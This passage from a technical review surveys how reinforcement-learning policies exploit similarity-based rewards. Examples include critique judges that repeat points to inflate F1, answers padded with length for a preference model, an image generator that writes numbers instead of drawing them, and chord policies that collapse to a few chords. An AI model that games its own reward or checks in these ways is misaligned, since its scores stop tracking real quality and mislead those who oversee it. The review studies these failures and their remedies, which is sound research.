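The difference between recall and F1 also mattered in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to judge other models' answers. Such a judge reads two answers, writes a critique of both and picks the better one. It can pick correctly by luck half the time, so the team also rewarded critiques that resembled a human's. To measure the resemblance, they used a separate language model instead of embeddings to list the points in each critique and match them. They then computed precision, recall and F1 from the matches, as with embedding similarity.

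Recall looked like the best choice at first. The team had labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect and checked how often each measure agreed with the labels. With the strongest scoring model, recall over all the points agreed in 46 cases and F1 in 42. But when the team trained a judge on recall, it produced too many criticisms, and its benchmark performance fell as its reward rose. The test on 49 critiques could not have revealed this, because no model had written them to score well on recall.

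F1 penalises a judge for adding many unmatched points, because they lower precision. After longer training, however, the judge began to repeat identical criticisms. Its responses became very long and its similarity reward rose, but it picked the better answer less often.

Wang and colleagues don't explain why repetition raised the score, but it may have done so because each copy counted as a separate match. Suppose the human makes two points and the judge makes four, one of which matches one of the human's. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. If the judge repeats the matching point five more times and every copy counts, precision rises to 6/9 and F1 to 0.57. The judge earned the similarity reward only when F1 exceeded 0.5, so in this example repetition would be enough to earn it. In response, the team instructed the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

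The team reports both failures without figures, so it isn't clear how quickly they appeared or how much damage they did. In the main experiments, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained with the F1 reward did better on all seven benchmarks than one trained without it, averaging 63.4% accuracy instead of 61.6%. The judge could earn the similarity reward only if it had also picked the right answer. When the team removed this condition, average accuracy was 62.8%, and in later training the critiques stopped improving or got worse.

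### Semantic rewards that helped

Li, Chang and colleagues had more success with PrefBERT, a small learned metric (*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, 2025). It takes a reference answer and a model's answer together and predicts a quality rating from 1 to 5, which is rescaled to between 0 and 1. The team trained it on about 19,000 rated answers, mostly long ones.

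They then trained language models, each with a different reward, to answer everyday questions and follow instructions. Besides PrefBERT and BERTScore, they tried ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share, and a preference model that scores answers without a reference. The table shows how often people and GPT-4 rated a 3-billion-parameter model's answers 4 or 5 out of 5.

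| Training reward | Rated 4 or 5 by people | Rated 4 or 5 by GPT-4 | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.8% | 53.2% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.7% | 40.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 41.5% | 47.9% | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 51.0% | 70.7% | 258 |
| Preference model | 31.7% | 71.6% | 710 |

People clearly preferred the model trained on PrefBERT. Training on the preference model led to a typical case of reward hacking, with very long answers that GPT-4 rated highly but people found annoying.

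The human ratings warrant some caution because four of the researchers rated the answers themselves, on 150 prompts, though they didn't know which model had written each answer. The published figures for PrefBERT are also inconsistent, since its success rate was at least 55% on each of the three datasets but only 51% overall.

The effect of training on BERTScore depended heavily on the size of the policy. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that GPT-4 rated 4 or 5 fell from 38.9% to 6.5% after this training. Human raters did not evaluate the smaller models.

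Li and colleagues describe the answers of the 3-billion-parameter models trained on BERTScore and ROUGE-L as generic and sometimes repetitive. When a prompt asked them to sort three AI technologies into categories, these models tended to define each technology instead. The team suggests that the two rewards changed too little during training to guide the models. Training may also push a policy that can't see the reference toward the average of several likely ones.

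PrefBERT works much like BLEURT, so its success is somewhat surprising. Both networks read an output and a reference and predict a human rating, yet the policies trained with PrefBERT didn't converge on a universal answer. The amount of training may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues went through their prompts once, while the English–German model went through its data more than twice before its BLEURT score peaked. Li and colleagues also used a KL penalty and started from a general-purpose language model.

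Training with PrefBERT raised the share of the policy's answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, from 29% to 81%. Raters often found the formatted answers easier to read, so this may have been a real improvement. It could also be the beginning of an exploit, if PrefBERT favours formatting even where it doesn't help. Longer training, with human ratings along the way, could show which it is.

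### Writing the number instead of drawing it

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used a similarity reward to make an image generator follow its prompts more closely. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, described each generated picture in a sentence. The reward was the BERTScore recall of this description, with the prompt as the reference.

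The method failed when the prompts asked for a certain number of animals. The generator learned to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA apparently took the writing as a description of the scene, so its sentence matched the prompt.

Researchers call this a typographic attack. The error arose before the BERTScore comparison, so a better text metric would have scored the same wrong description.

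The same reward made pictures match their prompts much better when each prompt paired one of 45 animals with riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. The generator got better at drawing "a dolphin riding a bike", which it had never drawn successfully before training. Black and colleagues attribute this to what it learned from the other prompts, because a prompt that never succeeds provides no useful reward of its own.

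Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons or artwork. The prompts didn't specify a style, and recall doesn't penalise anything that the prompt leaves out, so the reward did nothing to prevent this. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator's original training data may show animals doing chores mostly as cartoons, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. In the second case, the change of style would be a mild exploit.

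These good results depended partly on human supervision. For each method, the team looked for the last version of the generator before its pictures began to deteriorate, and used examples from that version.

The experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a 2023 version of LLaVA. Vision-language models are much better now, and a current one might well detect that a picture labelled "six" contains eight turtles. But the generator still controls everything the scoring model receives, including any writing in the picture.

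### Why false rewards hurt agents

Similarity rewards have also guided agents through games whose own rewards are rare. Huang and colleagues gave agents written instructions for each stage of a game, and an extra reward whenever the embedding of an agent's recorded behaviour was close to that of the current instruction. The games were Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game; Minigrid, in which the agent has to visit objects in a set order; and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game.

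They tested one reward based on a single frame and another based on changes over time. For comparison, they trained agents with no extra reward and agents with an exploration bonus, which uses no instructions. The table gives scores on each game's own scale, where higher is better. The last two rows use the team's own repair, described below.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
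|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity, single frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, changes over time | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Repaired single-frame similarity | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Repaired single-frame similarity and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Agents trained with either similarity reward did worse than agents given no extra reward in all three games, although the difference in Montezuma's Revenge was small. The agents received the similarity reward in large areas of the map where they had not completed the instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also received it for falling off cliffs.

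A similarity reward can make two kinds of error. A false positive rewards an agent that hasn't followed the instruction, and a false negative gives nothing to one that has. To compare their effects, Huang and colleagues started with a perfect reward and damaged it in two ways. In one version, they removed some of the rewards for completing an instruction. In the other, they kept all of those rewards and added a one-time reward of 0.1 at some of the map's locations. The added rewards reduced the agents' final scores more than the missing ones did.

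An instruction such as "pick up a tool, then fix a machine" shows why this might happen. If the agent gets the full reward for picking up the tool, it has little reason to fix the machine. If it completes both steps and gets no reward, it can still learn from the rewards for later instructions and from the game's own reward.

The team supports this with a theoretical argument. Let V*(s) be the most reward an agent can expect from situation s onward, and let h(s) be the estimate of V*(s) implied by the similarity reward. If h never exceeds V*, existing theory gives a limit on how far the agent's performance can fall short of optimal. The limit still holds after a false negative, which lowers h, but it may not hold after a false positive, which can push h above V*.

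The task probably affects how much worse false positives are. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose long tasks with very rare rewards, which may exaggerate the harm. In some tasks, a reward for partial success could help an agent explore.

Their repair makes the reward harder to earn:

r = max( 1[similarity ≥ threshold] − f, 0 )

The first term is 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The team sets the threshold so that a chosen share of examples of real success pass. The agent can collect the reward only once for each instruction. The second term, f, is how often the agent's recent behaviour passed the threshold for that instruction. If the scoring model detects "climb the ladder" on 60% of steps, something is probably wrong, and the reward falls from 1 to 0.4.

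The repair tripled the single-frame reward's score in Minigrid and raised it in Montezuma's Revenge, but lowered it in Crafter. Combining the repaired reward with the exploration bonus gave by far the best result in Montezuma's Revenge. In Minigrid, the combination did only slightly better than the exploration bonus alone. In Crafter, adding the repaired reward to the bonus lowered the score from 19.7 to 11.0.

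### A study that found no hacking

In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained agents with rewards from CLIP alone and saw no reward hacking. In a simulated house, the agents had to find objects, lift them or put them next to other objects. On a simulated Android phone, they had to open a named app.

The team recorded both CLIP's reward and the true success rate, which the agents never received. CLIP's reward overestimated success throughout, but the true success rate rose along with it and did not drop off within the training budget.

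The way the team converted similarity into a reward may explain part of this result. They compared the similarity between the current picture o and the goal l with the similarities for other goals l′:

p = exp( cos(o, l) / τ ) / Σ exp( cos(o, l′) / τ )

The sum runs over a set of goals that includes l, and τ controls how sharply p responds to small differences. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends as soon as the agent receives a reward of 1.

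Suppose the three goals are lifting a mug, lifting a book and lifting a ball. A picture of an ordinary room might have a similarity of 0.25 to each. A reward equal to the cosine similarity would give the agent 0.25 at every step for doing nothing. Under the formula, p is 1/3 for each goal, so with a threshold of 0.5 the agent gets nothing. If the agent lifts the mug and the similarity to that goal rises to 0.30, p for that goal rises to 0.99 when τ is 0.01.

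The comparison also cancels anything that affects the similarities for all the goals equally. If a bright window raises every similarity by 0.1, p doesn't change. But the comparison only helps with differences that the list of goals covers. If the list contains only objects to lift, CLIP could still accept a picture in which the mug merely stands on a high shelf.

Huang and colleagues also tested a version of their repair that gave a single reward of 1 for passing the threshold and left out the correction for frequency. For the single-frame reward, this version raised the Minigrid score from 12.4 to 31.2 and the Crafter score from 9.4 to 10.7, but the score in Montezuma's Revenge fell slightly. A threshold and a limit on repeated rewards can therefore make a large difference, though not in every game.

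Ending the episode has a similar effect because the agent can't collect the same false reward repeatedly. But the agent still has an incentive to seek one false reward, since a misleading view of the mug can earn it 1 and end the episode, just as lifting the mug would.

The tasks differed too. A single picture usually shows whether an app is open or an object is in the air. The game instructions could involve several steps in a fixed order, and the scoring models often missed errors in that order. Minigrid also represents objects as simple abstract shapes, unlike the pictures CLIP learned from. In the house, Baumli and colleagues found that larger CLIP models judged success more accurately and produced better agents, so scoring models that suit the task better probably reduce the problem.

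The two studies also used different tests. Baumli and colleagues checked whether true success fell after an initial rise. Their agents started from random behaviour, so even a flawed reward could improve them for a long time. Huang and colleagues checked whether the similarity reward was better than no extra reward or an exploration bonus. An agent could pass the first test and fail the second if false rewards slowed its learning without reversing it.

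A longer run might also have changed the result. The translation model's BLEURT score kept rising for thousands of steps while its translations became useless, and the judge began repeating its criticisms only late in training. Neither study of agents varied the reward formula, the tasks and the length of training separately, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. Training an agent in Crafter on the thresholded CLIP reward until well after its true score levels off would be a more demanding test.

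## Why optimised outputs become generic

False rewards lead a policy to plainly wrong outputs. A resemblance reward can also lead to acceptable but generic outputs, which fit many prompts or references moderately well but aren't specific to any of them.

Generic output often appears together with mode collapse and with repetition inside a single text, but each can occur alone. Suppose a prompt describes a Greek dinner with dry lamb and slow service, and a developer samples 100 reviews from each of three policies:

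- **Generic output.** The policy writes 100 different reviews along the lines of "Nice evening, decent food", and none mentions the lamb or the wait.
- **Mode collapse.** The policy writes the same detailed paragraph about the lamb all 100 times.
- **Repetition within a text.** The policy writes 100 different, specific reviews, but each one complains about the lamb four times.

Researchers have observed genericness, mode collapse and repetition. Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022), in *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, show a captioning model that gave four different photographs identical captions. Language models' fiction shows mode collapse without genericness. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models and repeatedly found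 names such as Elara and Elias. Elara is a distinctive name, and someone who read only one of the stories would have no reason to object to it. Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021), in *CIDEr-R*, found that captioning models trained on a similarity score called CIDEr-D repeated a word several times to reach the length of the reference.

### Why averaging favours the middle

Suppose a question has three equally good answers whose embeddings h₁, h₂ and h₃ are at right angles to each other. Each embedding has length 1, and the reward is an output's average cosine similarity to the three. For an output whose embedding u also has length 1, this is

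(u · h₁ + u · h₂ + u · h₃) / 3 = u · m

where m is the average of the three embeddings. The product u · m is largest when u points in the same direction as m, and it then equals the length of m, which is 1/√3, or about 0.58. An output that commits to the first answer has a similarity of 1 to that answer and 0 to the others, so it earns only 0.33. The best output points between all three answers and matches none of them.

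The same thing happens if the dataset has only one reference per prompt. The policy has no information about which of the three answers the reference gives, so its expected reward over many similar prompts is again the average.

The pull towards the middle depends on how much good answers differ. With ten perpendicular answers, committing to one answer scores 0.10 and the middle scores 0.32. If the three answers have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, the scores are 0.87 and 0.93. If the three are perpendicular but 80% of people give the first one, committing to it scores 0.80. The best possible output scores 0.81 and points almost exactly at that popular answer. Averaging therefore does the most harm when people would answer in many different ways.

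This argument shows that the best direction lies in the middle, but it doesn't show that any sensible text has such an embedding. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives an example where one does. Minimum Bayes risk decoding samples several answers from a model and keeps the one most similar, on average, to the rest. In the paper's example, a customer's router keeps losing its connection, and the prompt tells a support agent to give either repair steps or a draft email requesting a replacement, but not both. The method picked a response with a few repair steps and a line to send to the shop.

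Eikema and colleagues measured how common such choices are by building sets of candidate answers that differed in purpose, emotion or format. They checked how often the method's choice was also the one it would have made within a single group, such as lists or short replies. The two choices matched in 36% of cases with BERTScore as the similarity measure and 48% with BLEURT. Making the method sensitive to these groups raised its win rate against GPT-4o by up to 13.7 percentage points on an instruction-following test. Training on the same score could make compromises more common, because training changes which answers the model gives, while decoding only chooses among them.

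### Captions that describe too many pictures

Image captioning has long used a reward of this kind. *CIDEr* (2014) introduced a score for how closely a caption matches the way most people describe a picture. The score compares weighted counts of words and short phrases in the caption with those in each human caption, then averages the cosine similarities (*Attention-based transformer models for image captioning across languages*, 2025). Each picture in the standard dataset has about five human captions.

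Training captioning models on CIDEr makes their captions less diverse. *Describing like humans* (2019) combined CIDEr training with ordinary supervised training and found that giving CIDEr more weight raised accuracy but lowered diversity. *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning* (2020) reports that changing how the trained model samples its words can't restore the lost diversity.

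Honda and colleagues measured how specific the captions were by giving each one to a separate model, which tried to find the original picture among thousands. They also briefly fine-tuned the final layer of the CIDEr-trained captioner on human captions. One version of this fine-tuning gave extra weight to words the captioner rarely used.

| Training | Distinct words used | CIDEr | Correct picture ranked first |
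|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on CIDEr | 753 | 127.7 | 26.6% |
| Followed by fine-tuning | 1,458 | 118.7 | 30.6% |
| Followed by weighted fine-tuning | 1,964 | 107.3 | 33.5% |

As the captions became easier to match to their pictures, their CIDEr score fell. Both fine-tuned versions rose slightly, from 81.3 to 81.5, on a newer metric that agrees better with human judgement.

These results fit the averaging argument, since a detail that only one of five people mentions adds little to an average. But Honda and colleagues attribute the results to reinforcement learning itself. A captioner mostly samples common words from the start, and training can only reward what it samples. The original model never produced the words "tied" and "docked", which were needed to distinguish the four photographs. Both mechanisms could contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate them. If sampling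 is the main cause, changing the similarity score alone would not help much.

### Scoring against the closest reference

A developer with several references can reward similarity to the closest one instead of average similarity to all of them. In the example with three perpendicular answers, committing to one answer then scores 1.00 and the middle still scores 0.58, so the middle no longer gets the higher reward.

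This works only if the references include the answer that the policy chose. The table shows the expected reward when the developer has all three answers and when the references are drawn at random, in which case the same answer can come up twice.

| References | Score | Commits to one answer | Points between all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Average | 0.33 | **0.58** |
| All three | Closest | **1.00** | 0.58 |
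| One at random | Closest | 0.33 | **0.58** |
| Two at random | Closest | 0.56 | **0.58** |
| Three at random | Closest | **0.70** | 0.58 |

Scoring an output against its closest reference changes nothing when there is only one reference. Even two references are not quite enough to make committing to one answer score higher than staying in the middle. With 100 perpendicular answers, the developer would need 11 random references. Most demonstration datasets have one per prompt.

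A threshold can help when there is only one reference. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the cosine similarity s to a single reference text and rescales it:

r = 0 if s ≤ τ

r = (s − τ) / (1 − τ) otherwise

The paper introduces the threshold τ to stabilise training, but the threshold also changes which output is best. With τ = 0.6, the compromise never passes, while committing to an answer still earns a reward of 1 a third of the time. In this example, committing is better at any threshold above about 0.37. If different answers have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, the threshold has to be about 0.90 to make committing better, and a policy that rarely reaches it would have little to learn from.

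Neither change encourages variety. A policy that always gives the first answer gets the full 1.00 under closest-reference scoring, so the developer may only replace generic output with mode collapse.

### Hubs in high dimensions

The geometry of high-dimensional embedding spaces may strengthen the pull towards the average of the data. In 300 dimensions, random points are all nearly the same distance from one another. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains that a point slightly closer to the average then becomes the nearest neighbour of many others, although it is still far from all of them. Such a point is called a hub.

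Hubs also occur in the embeddings of real data. *GICDM* (2026) used several image encoders to list the five nearest neighbours of every picture. Even with the least affected encoder, the most frequent 1% of pictures appeared in these lists more than four times as often as the average picture, and 10% of pictures never appeared. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) warns that hubs can make document search return irrelevant or generic material for many unrelated queries.

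The link to resemblance rewards is plausible but indirect, because these papers study searches through existing items, not trained policies. Researchers also disagree about where hubs lie, and *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) says they form at the extremes of a dataset. A hub only has to be slightly closer than other items, so it may gain little under a reward equal to the raw cosine. It would gain more under a reward that ranks an output against alternatives. BLEURT's universal translations resemble hubs, but BLEURT doesn't compare two separate embeddings.

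### Repetitive chords in live accompaniment

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) studied a policy that plays chords along with a live melody. It chooses a chord for every sixteenth note, based only on the notes that came before. The team first trained it to imitate pairs of melodies and chords from pop and folk songs, then continued with reinforcement learning so that it could learn to recover from wrong guesses.

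Their main reward measured coherence, or how well the chords suit the melody. It averaged the scores of two types of model:

- **A contrastive model** works like CLIP, but with melodies and chords instead of images and captions. Its score is the cosine similarity.
- **A pair classifier** reads the melody and chords together and estimates the probability that they belong together, having learned from real pairs and randomly mixed ones.

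The team also trained versions of both that received only the rhythm, and trained every version twice from different random starting points. Four penalties covered invalid output, too much silence, stopping early and playing the same chord more than four times in a row.

The policy learned to repeat a few simple chords that suited the melody. This exploit combined all three failures: the chords would have suited many melodies, different performances sounded alike, and each one was repetitive. The penalty for repeated chords did not prevent this, and a policy can avoid the penalty entirely by alternating between two chords.

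Wu and colleagues' remedy, Generative Adversarial Post-Training (GAPT), adds a discriminator that trains alongside the policy and takes only the chords as input. The policy receives GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), in addition to the coherence reward. The discriminator can easily recognise endless simple chords as generated, while the coherence reward discourages realistic chords that ignore the melody.

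The team limited how fast the discriminator could learn. For the first 200 steps, it updated once for every five policy updates. After that, it updated only when the policy's average reward from it over the last three policy updates exceeded 1.0, which corresponds to D of about 0.63. It therefore stayed fixed until the policy was fairly convincing. In 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator updated 67 times.

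The table gives results for held-out melodies and for a dataset not used in training. Harmony is the share of the time the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity estimates the number of distinct patterns among the chord sequences. ReaLchords is an earlier system with the coherence reward but no discriminator.

| System | Harmony, held-out melodies | Diversity, held-out melodies | Harmony, new dataset | Diversity, new dataset |
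|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| GAPT without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Human chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. The result held across three training runs and with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. But the diversity measure uses a chord encoder from the coherence reward, so it misses differences that this encoder ignores.

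Pushing the model harder towards realistic output did not help. When Wu and colleagues doubled the weight on the discriminator's reward, harmony fell to 0.456 and diversity fell slightly. When they gave the discriminator the melody as well as the chords, diversity fell to 23.5. They suspect that the discriminator then memorised particular training pairs.

The version without a discriminator kept a KL penalty and a small entropy bonus, but its diversity still collapsed. Wu and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is insufficient in this setting. The penalty's weight was only 0.001, so a stronger one might have preserved more variety, though harmony might have suffered. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that the weight needs careful tuning.

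Twelve experienced musicians then played with ReaLchords, GAPT and the imitation-only system without knowing which was which. They played a fixed melody, improvised with a key change, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. On average, they rated GAPT highest for how well the harmony matched, how quickly the system adapted and how much control they felt they had. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed and control. One musician said that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

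The musicians didn't try GAPT without its discriminator, and ReaLchords had trained on only one of GAPT's three datasets. The musicians' ratings therefore support GAPT as a whole, and the evidence for the discriminator itself comes from the simulations.

### Typicality bias in human preferences

Even a reward model that predicts people's preferences perfectly may favour conventional text if people do. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this preference "typicality bias" and connects it to psychological findings that people like what is familiar and easy to process.

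They looked for it in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated language models' responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. For each response, they calculated the average log-probability per token under a base model, which is a language model before any training to follow instructions. They then estimated α in

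log-odds that response 1 is rated more helpful = α · (average log-probability of response 1 − that of response 2)

If raters were indifferent to typicality, α would be about zero. It was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another (standard error 0.07 for both). A response one standard deviation more typical had 42–47% higher odds of being preferred. In four other preference datasets, raters chose the more probable response 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, though GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one.

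The team models the learned reward as true quality plus α times the log-probability under the starting model π₀. Putting this into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( true quality of y / β )

Among equally good outputs, the last factor is the same, so the policy sharpens the starting model's distribution. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the four restaurant reviews have the squared distribution from before. Many jokes about coffee may be equally good, so a slight preference for familiar jokes can determine which one the model tells.

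The measured α doesn't show how strong the sharpening is, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, while the estimate uses the average log-probability per token. With β = 0.1, inserting α = 0.57 directly would give an exponent of 6.7. For a 100-token response, dividing α by the length first gives an exponent of about 1.06.

Supervised fine-tuning can also make outputs more generic. Zhang and colleagues measured how much a 70-billion-parameter model's continuations of poems differed in meaning at each stage of training. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, then to 10.8% after training on preferences, so most of the loss came during supervised fine-tuning.

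Verbalized sampling is a remedy that changes only the prompt. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. The idea is that a collapsed model tends to give the same joke when asked for one, but its most likely response to a request for a distribution is a varied list. With this method, the 70-billion-parameter model kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% under ordinary prompting.

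People noticed the difference too. They rated how dissimilar pairs of outputs were, from 1 to 4:

| Task | One output per request | Five outputs per request | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for five jokes gave nearly all of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all possible answers, or worse. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers per question, one version of verbalized sampling covered 87.2% of the correct answers, while asking for all possible answers covered 92.8%. Verbalized sampling also takes more computation than a single response and sometimes makes smaller models write worse.

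The chance that two characters in the collected stories shared a name was 7.3%. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cut this kind of repetition by 89% on average by having the models write stories with placeholders for names, then propose several sets of names with probabilities. Adding a running count of names already used brought the chance down to 0.4%. Banning the overused names was less successful because the models began to overuse others.

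### Models that are too varied

Model outputs are not always less varied than the reference data. In the music experiment, the imitation-only policy's chords were more varied than the human ones, especially on the new dataset. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found both too little and too much variety among language models.

They measure variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

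C(p) = Σ p(y)²

For the four restaurant reviews, the diners' value is 0.30. The collision ratio is a model's value divided by the human value. It is 1 when the model is as varied as people, 3.3 for the policy that always writes A, and 0.83 for one that writes all four reviews equally often.

The team asked four small models to answer questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were too uniform. For programming problems, the team compared the structure of programs instead of looking for exact matches. Both Gemma models were too uniform and both Qwen models were too varied. The excess variety may partly reflect mistakes, because the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

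Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both above and below. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model's median came within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move a ratio further from 1. One Qwen model started close to 1 on the surveys, but its ratio on one of them rose to 2.22 before falling back towards 1.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the error:

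| C(p) − C(q) | ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the human distribution and q is the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning reduces this divergence directly, so enough data eventually corrects the variety too. But the right amount of variety doesn't guarantee the right answers. A policy that wrote D 40% of the time and A 10% of the time, with B and C unchanged, would have a ratio of exactly 1.

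This finding is compatible with typicality bias. Fine-tuning on human answers trains the model to match the population's distribution of answers, while preference training steers it towards the answers people prefer. Skobelev and colleagues note that collecting more preference data doesn't remove a bias in those preferences.

### When the conventional output is right

Conventional text is often better, as the ratings of GPT-2's random samples suggested. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which greater randomness in sampling was weakly linked to novelty and more strongly linked to incoherence. Zhang and colleagues matched their pairs for correctness but not clarity, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for responses that are easier to read.

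A loss of variety can also be hard to see in a single output, as with the policy that always writes the same review. According to a LessWrong post, *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2*, Qwen3 chooses Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. Any single "Wednesday" is a good answer, so people who judge one or two responses at a time would not notice the bias.

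Genericness is easier to detect in a single output. A developer can show a reader one review and several prompts and ask which prompt the review was written for, much as Honda and colleagues did with captions and pictures. If the reader can't tell, the review is generic, unless the visits were alike. A diner who had an ordinary meal with friendly service can reasonably write "Good food, friendly service".

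Eikema and colleagues accept that a compromise between answers, such as "The answer could be either A or B", may be appropriate when the model is uncertain. The router response was wrong because the prompt called for one format.

The musicians valued convention too. One praised GAPT for finding the right chord to resolve a suspension, a held note that temporarily clashes with the harmony. Resolving a suspension is one of the most predictable moves in Western music.

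## Frozen discriminators and discriminators trained alongside the policy

The discriminator that restored variety to the chord accompaniments kept training as the policy changed. A developer could instead train a discriminator once, freeze it and use it like any other reward model. This is simpler and keeps the reward stable, but it changes what the policy learns.

### Overshooting the teacher

Suppose a teacher model gives answers of type A 80% of the time and type B 20% of the time, and a student model does the reverse. An ideal discriminator scores each type by the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, so A scores log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and B scores log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. A frozen discriminator keeps giving these scores however much the student changes. Replacing B with A therefore always raises the reward, and the policy that maximizes reward writes A every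 time, although the teacher writes B 20% of the time.

If the discriminator trains alongside the student, the gap between the two scores closes as the student approaches the teacher's frequencies, as with the four restaurant reviews. If the student overshoots them, B scores higher.

| Student's share of A | Score of A minus score of B, frozen | Score of A minus score of B, co-trained |
|---|---|---|
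| 20% | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| 50% | 2.77 | 1.39 |
| 80% | 2.77 | 0 |
| 95% | 2.77 | −1.56 |

The objective causes the overshoot, since the frozen scores were exactly right for the student the discriminator trained against. A KL penalty can correct it, but only at one strength. With the original student as the starting model, the earlier formula for the best policy gives exactly 80% when β is 1. The student stops at 50% when β is 2 and reaches 98% when β is 0.5.

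Freezing the discriminator also makes its scores more prone to error, because it is never trained on the new kinds of answers the student starts to write.

### Learning from GPT-5-Chat

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, from Microsoft Research, tested both kinds of discriminator with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. Its method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), used 200,000 prompts from people's conversations with chatbots and one GPT-5-Chat answer to each. The students were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

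The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an extra layer that outputs a single score s. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt:

loss = −log σ( s(teacher's answer) − s(student's answer) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the teacher's answer scores two points higher and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a hard prompt that lowers both equally doesn't change it. With a 3-billion-parameter student, this pairwise loss worked better than the usual one, which labels each answer separately.

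Training makes three passes through the data. In the first, a warm-up, the student learns to copy the teacher's answers through supervised fine-tuning, and the discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. In the other two, the student writes eight answers to each prompt and receives the discriminator's scores as rewards, while the discriminator trains on the same answers.

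The table shows results on 500 held-out prompts. GPT-4o graded each answer against a reference answer of its own, and a score of 50 means the two were equally good. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7, and its answers averaged 329 tokens.

| Student | Score before training | Score after fine-tuning | Score after GAD | Tokens after fine-tuning | Tokens after GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
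| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GAD beat fine-tuning for every student, and the largest student slightly outscored its teacher. Human annotators also preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in nearly all the comparisons. They preferred the alternative less than 30% of the time.

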